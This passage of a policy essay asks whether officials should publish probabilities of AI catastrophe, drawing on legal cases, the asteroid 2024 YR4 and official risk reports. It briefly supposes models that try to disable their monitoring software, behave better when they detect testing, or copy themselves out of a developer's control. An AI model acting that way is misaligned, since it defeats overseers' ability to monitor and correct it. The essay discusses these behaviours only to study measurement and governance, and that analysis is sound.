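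The figure would still have been useful in L'Aquila. The 2009 earthquake killed about one in 230 of a city of 70,000. With a 0.5% chance of another like it, an average resident's risk of dying that week would be

0.005 × 1/230 ≈ 1 in 46,000.

That hardly justifies emptying the city, since the evacuation would prove unnecessary 199 times out of 200. But a family in an old stone house might face ten times the average risk, and could sleep in the car after a strong tremor. De Bernardinis's reassurance discouraged this easy precaution, which made sense even at a low probability.

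Publishing the figures routinely also makes them less alarming. The volcano notice at Mammoth Lakes caused uproar in 1982 partly because residents had never seen one before. A probability that appears every week, mostly unchanged, attracts little attention, and when it jumps people can compare it with the usual level. Routine publication also reduces the influence of someone like Giuliani, whose audience had no other source of odds. The US Geological Survey now routinely issues aftershock forecasts, which give the probability of further earthquakes of various sizes over the next day, week, month and year. Italy's system sent its forecasts to civil protection officials but not to the public.

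Nobody could run such a system for AI catastrophe, because there is no record of small AI takeovers to extrapolate from. A government could still copy the practice of publishing its view on a fixed schedule, even in quiet periods, so that people don't take an official's probability as a sign of an emergency.

### When a regulator seems to have decided already

An American regulator is unlikely to be charged with manslaughter for something she says, but a company's lawyers might use it to try to remove her from a decision. The Constitution's guarantee of due process includes an impartial decision-maker. For agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), courts apply a stricter test of impartiality when the agency judges a particular company than when it writes a rule for a whole industry.

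The stricter test comes from a case against the Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools. The FTC had accused the schools of deceptive advertising, including the claim that their courses qualified students to become airline stewardesses. After 16 days of hearings and 52 witnesses, an examiner dismissed the charges. FTC staff appealed to the commissioners, who act as judges in such cases. While the appeal was pending, the chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, gave a speech to newspaper people criticising advertisements that promised, among other things, a career as "an airline's hostess by attending a charm school". The commissioners, including Dixon, then reversed the examiner on six of the 13 charges.

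A federal appeals court threw out the commission's order. Judge Edward Tamm wrote in *Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1970) that a commissioner must stand aside if "a disinterested observer" could conclude that he had "in some measure" judged the facts and the law of a particular case before hearing it. The court worried in part that a commissioner who has taken a public position will find it hard to back down. Dixon's participation was enough to void the order even though the others would have had a majority without him, because nobody can measure one member's influence on the rest.

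The same judge set the looser test nine years later. A new FTC chairman, Michael Pertschuk, wanted to restrict television advertising aimed at children. He had said in a speech that advertisers exploited children's inexperience and that sugary food could harm them, and the advertisers asked the courts to disqualify him from the rulemaking. A lower court agreed, but the D.C. Circuit reversed it in *Association of National Advertisers, Inc., et al. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1979). The court held that an official making a rule is disqualified only if there is "clear and convincing" proof of "an unalterably closed mind" on matters critical to the outcome.

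Tamm's reasoning applies to AI policy. Judging a company means finding out who did what and when. Making a rule depends on broader facts, which he said involve prediction and risk assessment. An official can't discuss policy without assuming some of those facts. He added that nobody could seriously expect members of Congress not to prejudge issues, so a senator who gives her p(doom) runs no legal risk under either test.

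Pertschuk's legal victory did him little good. He had already withdrawn from the proceeding, and Congress still curbed the agency's power over children's advertising in 1980. The FTC dropped the rule the next year.

### The attempts to disqualify Lina Khan

Lina Khan, the FTC chair who later gave her p(doom) on a podcast, had become known for criticising large technology companies. In July 2021, a month after she took office, Facebook asked the FTC to exclude her from its competition case against the company, citing her academic articles, her work for a congressional inquiry and her tweets. The agency rejected the request because no proceeding was pending before the commissioners.

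Facebook then took its objection to federal court, where Judge James Boasberg rejected it in 2022. He held that Khan had acted more like a prosecutor than a judge when she voted to sue, and that prosecutors don't have to be as neutral. He saw no personal animosity beyond her views on competition law, and thought the president had presumably chosen her partly because of those views.

By July 2022 Facebook, now called Meta, was buying Within, which made fitness apps for virtual reality headsets. This time Khan might have to sit as a judge, so the stricter test applied, and Meta had better evidence. In 2018 she had said she hoped the FTC would look closely at any new acquisition Facebook announced and block it. In the FTC's *Order Denying Petition for Recusal*, her colleagues, voting without her, refused to remove her from the case. They said her remark was about social networks and came before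 she joined the agency and before the Within deal existed, whereas Dixon was in office when he spoke about a case awaiting his decision.

The order is not entirely convincing, since a hope that the FTC will block Facebook's next acquisition would seem to cover Within. The agency's top ethics official had concluded that Khan would break no ethics rule by taking part, but advised her to step aside to avoid the appearance of bias (memo quoted in Bloomberg Law's *FTC Rejected Ethics Advice for Khan Recusal on Meta Case* (2023)). Christine Wilson, a Republican commissioner, dissented, and she resigned partly because of the dispute, according to Reason (2023). Amazon had also tried to exclude Khan, without success at that point (Fortune, 2023). The FTC dropped its case over Within in February 2023 after failing to persuade a federal judge to halt the deal, so no appeals court decided whether Khan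 could have judged it.

### Applying the tests to "15%"

No American court seems to have ruled on whether a regulator's stated probability of AI catastrophe shows prejudgment, so anything said about it is a prediction. Three kinds of statement would probably fare differently:

| What the regulator says | If she is judging one company | If she is making a rule for all |
|---|---|---|
| "I'd put AI catastrophe at 15%" | Probably safe | Almost certainly safe |
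| "I'd put it at 15% that this company's model causes one", while its case is before her | Probably disqualified | Probably safe |
| "AI will kill us all, and no evidence could change my mind" | Probably disqualified | Probably disqualified |

Khan's podcast answer was of the first kind, since it named no company and concerned no case. If the FTC later had to judge whether an AI developer had lied about its privacy settings, a belief about human extinction would have little bearing on the facts. It would matter more if the developer were accused of falsely advertising its model as safe. Even then, a general probability for all of AI implies little about one model, but a careful regulator would want a lawyer's opinion before stating one publicly.

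In rulemaking, stating a probability should help an official. If she puts the chance of catastrophe at 15%, she also allows an 85% chance that it won't happen, so it is hard to argue that she has an unalterably closed mind. That would be easier to argue if she had said flatly that AI is deadly or that the danger is a hoax. She would be safer still if she said what evidence would raise or lower her estimate.

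A regulator takes a bigger risk when she talks about a company's opinions. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked the FTC's demand for documents from Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors the press. She found that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting, according to Chen and Moore (2025), *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*. ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*, an advocate's account, cites public statements by the agency's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as signs of that motive. An appeals court voted two to one against lifting the order while the FTC appealed, according to the legal blog Notice & Comment. An official who mocked an AI company's warnings and then opened an investigation into it might likewise have her remarks used in court as evidence of retaliation.

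### Official speech and private speech

In the United States, whether free speech protects an official who says "personally" depends mainly on whether speaking was part of her job. Richard Ceballos, a deputy district attorney in Los Angeles, wrote a memo arguing that a sheriff's deputy had misrepresented facts to obtain a search warrant, and said that his superiors then punished him for it. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against him. It held that the First Amendment doesn't protect public employees from discipline by their employer for what they say as part of their official duties.

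An employee who speaks as a citizen on a matter of public concern has more protection than one who speaks as part of her job. Courts weigh her interest in speaking against the agency's interest in doing its work. This test dates from a 1968 case about a teacher's letter to a newspaper. Suppose a scientist at a federal AI institute tells Congress, while presenting the institute's test results, that she puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 20%. Her employer could probably discipline her for departing from the agreed text. If she publishes the same figure in an essay she wrote at the weekend, she has a reasonable claim to protection. The institute could answer that AI companies will no longer trust her to test their models fairly. No court has settled how to weigh these interests in such a case.

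Federal law separately protects employees who disclose evidence of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. A test result showing that a model could help someone make a nerve agent might well qualify, but a p(doom) alone probably would not, because it isn't specific. Political appointees have much less protection of any kind, since a president who dislikes their views can usually dismiss those who help make policy.

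In Britain the main constraints are codes of conduct. The Ministerial Code sets out collective responsibility and requires ministers to clear major interviews and announcements with Downing Street, but it doesn't mention personal probabilities. If the cabinet has never agreed on the chance of AI catastrophe, a minister who says 10% is not obviously contradicting the cabinet. She would come much closer to doing so if she said 50% the week after the cabinet had decided against a pause. In practice, the prime minister interprets the code and can dismiss her regardless of it.

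Ministers must also give Parliament accurate and truthful information, and under the code, those who knowingly mislead Parliament are expected to offer their resignation. So a minister who has formed an estimate can decline to give it to a committee, but she shouldn't say that she has never formed one.

The Civil Service Code requires staff of the AI Security Institute to give ministers honest, evidence-based advice, even when it is unwelcome, and to remain politically impartial. They may not release official information without permission, even after they leave. After leaving the institute, Geoffrey Irving was free to publish his own 50% estimate, but not confidential test results that might have supported it. While he worked there, he would normally have needed clearance to give the figure to a reporter, though he could have put it in a memo to the minister.

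Outside advisers can speak more freely, but within limits. David Nutt, a professor of psychopharmacology, chaired the council that advises the British government on illegal drugs. In early 2009 he published an article comparing ecstasy with horse riding, and calculated that riding caused serious harm about once in 350 outings and ecstasy about once in 10,000 doses. The home secretary rebuked him for the comparison, and he apologised. That October her successor dismissed him for criticising the government's decision on cannabis, saying that Nutt could not be both an adviser and a campaigner against government policy. Several council members resigned in protest, and the government later adopted principles that protect its advisers' freedom to publish and discuss their research. Judging by Nutt's case, an AI adviser who states a 20% probability of catastrophe is probably safer than one who also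 criticises ministers for not acting on it.

### Could a number prove that a government knew?

Government lawyers may also worry that if a minister puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% and a disaster follows, the victims could use her figure to show that the government knew of the danger and did nothing. Campaigners are already trying something similar against AI companies. On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new models (Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

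The first pages of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quote the companies' leaders at length. The plaintiffs say that the defendants put "intolerably high odds" on disaster, and add that they "are not wrong". The only figure in these quotations comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". The complaint also quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, though neither gave a number. Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Zuckerberg mentioned "safety concerns".

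The complaint also shows how lawyers can add detail to an event that a speaker left vague. It says the threat Amodei described includes a large-scale biological attack. But the 25% comes from a September 2025 news report, and the biological attack comes from a report of his July 2023 appearance before senators. He may have had such attacks in mind both times, but a reader would not guess that the remarks were more than two years apart.

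As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Courts generally allow a party's own statements as evidence against it, so the quotations may well be admissible, but they may not prove anything unlawful. The companies could argue that expressing worry about the technology as a whole does not amount to an admission about a particular product. If the tactic works, executives will stop stating their estimates publicly, which would leave the public less informed.

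The tactic would be much harder to use against the American government. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), social workers had received repeated reports that a father was beating his small son, but left the boy with him until the beatings caused permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not generally oblige the state to protect people from private violence, even when officials knew of the danger. A federal statute does allow some negligence claims, but not over policy choices. In 1984 a judge found the government liable for failing to warn people living near the Nevada nuclear test site about fallout. An appeals court overturned that decision in 1987, ruling that deciding what to tell them was a matter of policy. A decision not to regulate AI would surely count as policy too.

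American courts have been more willing to hear claims against officials who gave false assurances. In 2019 an appeals court let residents of Flint, Michigan, sue officials who allegedly knew the city's water was contaminated but told people it was safe to drink. As in L'Aquila, the officials' reassurances exposed them to legal action.

European human rights law, which British courts also apply, gives more weight to what a government knew. In 1991 experts warned the authorities in Istanbul that methane could explode at a rubbish tip beside a slum. The methane exploded in 1993 and killed 39 people. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2004 that Turkey had violated their right to life, because the authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk and had not taken the necessary steps.

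It is uncertain whether a stated probability of AI catastrophe could meet that standard. A 20% chance within ten years may be a real risk, but a court might not call it immediate, and judges usually leave governments wide discretion over safety spending. A claim would be more plausible after a smaller disaster, such as an AI system shutting down hospitals, if officials had known about the specific weakness that caused it. In that case, a general p(doom) would be much weaker evidence than a test report that officials had left unread.

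Refusing to give a number also wouldn't protect a government much. The experts in Istanbul didn't have to state a percentage for their warning to count. The directors of the AI Security Institute have already warned the prime minister in a letter that AI could outrun people's capacity to control it, and a lawyer or a public inquiry would start with that letter. A minister who had said 5%, explained why, and recorded what she did about it could at least show that she had considered the danger.

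## When an institution gives the number: an asteroid, and AI

If a reporter had asked a minister on 18 February 2025 how likely an asteroid was to hit the Earth in 2032, the minister could have quoted NASA's figure of 3.1% and left NASA to defend it. She would not have needed an opinion of her own. Two days later, she could have quoted NASA's new figure of 0.28% without being accused of changing her mind.

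### From 1% to 3% to almost nothing

Astronomers discovered the asteroid, 2024 YR4, in December 2024 and announced in January that it had about a 1% chance of striking the Earth on 22 December 2032. It is roughly 60 metres across, large enough to destroy a city but not a civilisation. The estimate peaked at 3.1%, which NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) describes as the highest probability the agency had recorded for an object of that size or larger. New observations that night lowered the estimate to 1.5%. CBS News' *Odds of asteroid YR4 2024 hitting Earth in 2032* reported a 0.28% chance a day later, and within a week of the peak NASA concluded that the asteroid posed no significant threat.

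NASA calculates the probability that an asteroid will hit Earth from observations rather than by polling its experts. Telescopes record where the asteroid appears against the stars, and because each measurement is slightly off, many slightly different orbits fit the record. A computer follows those orbits forward to the date of the close approach, when the asteroid's possible positions form a long ellipse. The probability of impact is the share of those orbits that hit Earth, as Popular Science's *How do scientists calculate the probability that an asteroid could hit Earth?* explains.

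A simplified version shows why the figure climbed. Treat the ellipse as a line 1.27 million kilometres long, with the asteroid equally likely to be anywhere on it. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide and lies somewhere on the line, so the chance of a hit is

12,700 / 1,270,000 = 1%.

More observations shorten the line. If it shrinks to 410,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance is

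12,700 / 410,000 ≈ 3.1%.

If it shrinks a little further and the Earth is no longer on it, the chance is zero.

Although the figure will probably rise, astronomers have no reason to raise it in advance, because a probable small rise balances an improbable large fall. Suppose tonight's observations will shorten the first line by a tenth. There is a 90% chance that the Earth stays on it, which would lift the probability from 1% to 1.11%, and a 10% chance that the Earth drops off, which would make it zero. The average is still 1%. If this happens night after night, the usual result is a run of small increases followed by a drop to zero. A newspaper reader who sees only the increases will think that the danger is growing.

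Astronomers told the public to expect the odds to rise and then fall, and they did so while the odds were still rising. Smithsonian magazine's *Astronomers Raise Odds of Asteroid Impact in 2032 to 2.3 Percent* quotes Juan Cano of the European Space Agency (ESA), who said the probability would keep rising "until the moment when the Earth falls out of that uncertainty region". Richard Binzel, who invented the scale that astronomers use to rate such threats, expected the number to "bounce around" before it reached zero, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Chance of Asteroid Strike in 2032 Drops Sharply After Record-Setting Rise*. When the odds collapsed, the drop therefore looked like what astronomers had predicted. A minister whose personal estimate fell by nine-tenths in two days without such a warning would have looked either foolish or intimidated.

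However, Toshi Hirabayashi, who wrote the Popular Science article, thinks a probability alone may not have guided the public well. He suggests that agencies could wait for more data or find a better measure. Waiting would have spared people some worry, but the observations go to a shared public database, so an amateur could have calculated the probability and announced that NASA was hiding a 3% chance of disaster.

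The agencies had also settled in advance when to tell governments. Once the probability passed 1%, NASA had to notify other American agencies, the United Nations and an international group that plans space missions against asteroids. Officials therefore didn't have to decide in January whether 1% was alarming, and no one could plausibly accuse NASA of raising the alarm to protect its budget. The rule left governments free to decide what to do.

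Binzel's Torino Scale, which runs from 0 to 10, worked similarly. The asteroid reached 3, a rating for objects more than about 20 metres across with at least a 1% chance of impact, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The chances of an asteroid hitting Earth in 2032 have changed* (2025). The official description of that level says further observations will most likely bring the rating back to 0.

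These figures are trustworthy because astronomers regularly test the method behind them. They check their calculated orbits whenever they predict where an asteroid will appear the next night, and about a dozen times since 2008 they have spotted a small asteroid hours before it struck and correctly predicted the impact. ESA also runs its own calculation, so a mistake at NASA would probably show up as a disagreement between the two. The outcomes add little evidence. Before 2024 YR4, the best-known scare was Apophis, a larger asteroid whose estimated chance of impact reached 2.7% in 2004. Astronomers have since ruled it out as a threat for at least a century. If the figures for both asteroids were right, there was a 94% chance that neither would hit, so two misses are only weak evidence that the figures were accurate.

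Nobody can calculate the odds of an AI catastrophe the way astronomers calculate the odds of an asteroid impact. An institution that wanted to give a figure would have to collect its members' personal probabilities and combine them. Several bodies are well placed to try this, but none has so far.

### Experts who agree that they disagree

The International AI Safety Report is the obvious candidate to provide an institutional estimate for AI. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 summit that Matt Clifford helped to prepare. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominate people to its advisory panel. Britain's AI Security Institute helps to run its secretariat, and Kanishka Narayan wrote one of the forewords to the 2026 edition. The report would have been the natural source for him to quote when reporters asked him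 about extinction that September, but it contained no estimate of the probability.

The international report's wording on the chance that people lose control of AI has barely changed in three editions. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) called the likelihood of extreme failures "highly contentious" and said that expert opinion could offer guidance but "cannot replace research". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) divided experts into those who find loss of control implausible, those who think it likely, and those who see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm would be so great. The 2026 edition again reports that experts' views vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

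The list of contributors helps to explain the caution, because no single figure would have satisfied all of them. Bengio himself gave about 20% in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Arvind Narayanan and Thomas Dietterich among its senior advisers. Narayanan thinks nobody can justify such a probability, and Dietterich refused to fill in a survey that asked for one. Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group.

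The report's procedure doesn't require unanimity, though. Reviewers comment on drafts, and the writers decide which comments to adopt. They could have printed the range of their colleagues' estimates and the number who declined to give one. The writers aren't opposed to forecasts either. The 2026 edition draws on work by the Forecasting Research Institute and lists probabilistic risk assessment among the methods adapted for AI. It also explains that governments wanted the report so that institutions could respond to each risk in proportion to its severity and likelihood. A minister can't work out a proportionate response from the words "varies widely".

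The report can be definite when there is evidence. In February 2026 it concluded that current AI systems could not cause a loss of control. But it comes out only once a year, and by September Scribner could compare that conclusion with recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

Bengio also co-leads the United Nations' scientific panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa. The General Assembly approved its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Its first full report is due in 2027, but in July it published a shorter one, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which the panel's members wrote in about a month and a half. They warn, without giving any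 probabilities, that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than ways of managing the risks, that this "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems.

They do quote an expert panel's median forecast for American productivity growth, about 1.2% a year by 2030 and nearly 2% if AI advances rapidly, even though the report says economic forecasts differ by a factor of ten. It is hard to see why they should treat loss of control differently, unless they think experts' opinions on that subject are worth much less. If they do, saying so would help readers.

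Bengio came close to giving a reason at the launch when he said that nobody knows how capable AI will be in two years, or even six months, and that governments should therefore choose policies that hold up in every plausible scenario, according to the United Nations transcript. This is good advice when such policies have few drawbacks. A long pause in development would also hold up if AI advanced very fast, but whether it is worth the drawbacks depends on whether "plausible" means a probability of 0.1% or 40%.

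A reporter from the news agency AFP asked whether the panel should be able to warn that a certain course could end humanity. Bengio answered that the panel gathers evidence and leaves governments to decide what they want, because mixing the two distorts the truth. That is a good reason for the panel not to recommend a pause, but it doesn't justify leaving out a probability, which is a claim about what will happen rather than what anybody should want.

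### Where AI sits on official lists of risks

The British government already publishes probabilities for disasters. Its National Risk Register places each risk in one of five bands: under 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and over 25%. These probabilities cover two years for malicious acts such as terrorism and five years for everything else. Officials estimate the chance of a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version they consider plausible, and outside experts then challenge the estimate. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a 5% to 25% chance that an unknown germ causes a catastrophic pandemic, with up to half the population falling ill, and a health secretary can quote that figure instead of offering a personal one.

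An AI minister can't, because the bands don't cover AI. The UK government separates acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which weaken the country over many years. It classes AI as chronic and includes it in a separate document, the *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), alongside 25 other long-term problems. The register does cover how AI might worsen acute risks such as cyberattacks.

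The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, complained in 2023 that AI was missing from the register's acute risks. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office that the government kept all risks under review and already treated AI as a chronic one. The next register, published in July, still classed AI as a chronic risk.

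The classification suits job losses and the slow spread of disinformation, but not an AI system that copies itself out of its developer's control and shuts down hospitals within three days. That would be an acute risk, which the government defines as a sudden event needing an emergency response.

If officials did put AI catastrophe on the register's scale, the lower bands would be useful. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert medians for 2030, 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid, are both "remote" on the intelligence agencies' scales, but the register would put them at least one band apart. The register's five-year limit is more of a problem, because the same experts gave 5% by 2050 with rapid progress, and the limit would exclude most of the danger they expect. The "reasonable worst case" also leaves out highly unlikely extremes, so officials might discard extinction before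 anybody had estimated its probability.

The US Congress has already asked for expert estimates of the likelihood of catastrophic and existential risks. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which includes that request, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to have these risks assessed over the next 30 years. The research organisation RAND (2024) carried out the assessment, which covered AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

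According to its abstract, RAND's report estimates likelihood only "where feasible", and a section of the report explains why it does not focus on probabilities. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to count, as there is for supereruptions, and RAND offers no single figure for one. One of its authors, Robert Lempert, is known for methods of choosing policies that do tolerably well across many possible futures, without an agreed probability for each. Such methods are more useful to a minister who has already decided to spend money on AI than to one who has to decide whether AI deserves more money than supervolcanoes. The Act also calls for a new report only every ten years, and the 2024 assessment predates nearly all the systems that alarmed people in 2026.

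### Making an official estimate compulsory

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers of the most advanced AI to submit each system to a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing it, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would gather data on how likely each system was to cause incidents such as a loss of control, and send Congress a plan for permanent oversight.

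The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee and has not become law. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. President Trump took the opposite approach in September 2026, when he signed a voluntary agreement with AI companies. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a low perceived chance that the federal government will adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years, and advises decision-makers to consider steps that don't depend on its doing so.

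The bill would not produce an official p(doom). It would produce something narrower that outsiders could check. Suppose the department runs a model 10,000 times on realistic tasks, and in 40 of them the model tries to disable the software that monitors it. That is 0.4% of runs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement by AI researchers, recommends trying to measure how often methods of control succeed. If a second safeguard catches 95% of the attempts, the model gets past it in

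0.4% × 5% = 0.02% of runs.

At a million runs a day, that is 200 uncaught attempts. A regulator would want to know this, but she still would not know whether any of the 200 could do serious damage, and most of the disagreement about catastrophe is over that question. The measured rate could also be too low, since models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may behave better when they do.

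Figures like these could at least support a rule like NASA's 1%. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that a working group of the UN panel agree on a definition of risk, including loss of control, and suggest thresholds for judging it. The panel's July report notes that AI companies still set their own thresholds and that nobody outside the companies verifies them.

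### What agreed wording can hide

People who want institutions to speak instead of officials usually point to institutions' procedures, which keep one person's mood from deciding the answer, let dissenters put their views on record, and allow the work to continue when a minister leaves. That continuity is a real advantage, and work on the International AI Safety Report has already continued after two British prime ministers left office.

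But publishing every year is of limited use if the wording can't show a change in opinion. Suppose that in 2024 a third of the experts put the chance of losing control at 0.1%, a third at 5% and a third at 60%, and that by 2026 the first group had moved to 1% and the second to 50%. The average would have risen from about 22% to 37%, and two-thirds of the experts would now put the chance at 50% or more. "Expert opinion varies greatly" would describe both years. The astronomers' readers could see the estimate rise from 1% to 3%, but readers of the Safety Report can't tell whether two years of startling progress in AI changed any expert's mind.

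The extent of the dissent isn't clearly recorded either. The "some" in the 2025 edition's "some consider it likely to occur" could be three experts or fifty. A government would react very differently to three than to fifty, and could hardly find out the number without running its own survey.

Negotiation also affects what the text includes. Ressa told reporters that when 40 scientists have to agree, they build towards the centre, and she called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". If the panel had to agree unanimously on a probability, and 39 members thought 20% while one thought 0.1%, all 40 could sign only the statement that the chance is at least 0.1%. That would be true, but newspapers would report that the United Nations puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a thousand. The panel asks only for broad agreement, and no member has to endorse every point, so one sceptic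 could not hold it to 0.1%. There is still a pull towards what most members can tolerate, which matters more for extinction than for most subjects because so much of the expected loss comes from possibilities that only a minority takes seriously.

An institution's silence can also suit ministers. A minister who is asked for her own estimate can safely say that she follows the experts, even though they haven't given an estimate, and she could keep giving that answer for years.

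### Publishing each member's estimate without a name

A panel could avoid negotiating a single figure by collecting each member's probability privately and publishing them all without names, much as the Fed does with its dot plot. The flu advisers of 1976 were willing to give probabilities anonymously, but the study that used their answers came out too late, so a panel would need to publish on fixed dates.

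A panel would first have to define the event. The 272 experts in the chart that Scribner reproduces gave false information a 12.8% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. Hardly anyone believes that false information has a one-in-eight chance of killing hundreds of millions of people by then, so "catastrophic" must have meant something much milder to them. The panel could ask for the chance that AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, once under current law and once with a particular bill in force. Answers have shifted a lot with the format, so the form should also let people answer "1 in 100,000" as easily as "5%".

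The choice of members would matter even more. A government could appoint sceptics to get a low figure, or people like Irving to justify a pause. An existing group, such as the contributors to the International AI Safety Report, would be harder to rig, because its organisers chose its members before anyone thought of asking for a number. Members who think the question has no sensible answer should be able to say so, and the panel should publish how many did, because if 15 out of 40 decline, the other 25 answers don't represent the panel.

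Then there is the question of how to summarise the answers. Take a panel of 21 in which 12 members say 1% and nine say 50%. The median is 1%. The average is

(12 × 1% + 9 × 50%) / 21 = 22%.

By the rough calculation used earlier, a long pause is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 1.25%, so the median would count against the pause and the average strongly for it. The median is useful because one extreme answer can't move it much. If 20 members say 2% and one says 99%, the median stays at 2% while the average rises to nearly 7%. But in the original panel of 21, a median of 1% would hide the nine members who think catastrophe is as likely as not. The panel should therefore publish every answer, and ministers who prefer one summary to another should have to explain why.

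Anonymity would protect a government scientist who thinks the chance is 50% and works for a minister who thinks it is negligible, but it would also make members harder to hold to account. If each member kept the same code letter from year to year, readers could see that member K had gone from 5% to 20%, and could tell whether the panel's estimates had moved because members changed their minds or because new members joined. However, if a letter disappears in the same year that a well-known member resigns, readers will know whose it was. Written reasons would be valuable, but colleagues may recognise a member's style. The panel could release the names after five years, which is about how long the Fed holds back its transcripts, though some people would probably refuse to join on those terms.

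A panel could also adopt a threshold, for example that a minister must make a statement to Parliament if the panel's median estimate passes 5%. Members would then be tempted to raise or lower their estimates depending on whether they wanted a statement. Astronomers face less of this temptation because anyone with the observations can repeat their calculation. It might be safer to require the minister to respond to every set of estimates.

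None of this would require many resources, and Irving could have taken part while he was chief scientist of the AI Security Institute. His 50% would have appeared as one unnamed estimate among many. Members of Parliament would not have known it was his, but they could have asked the institute's directors whether it was too high.
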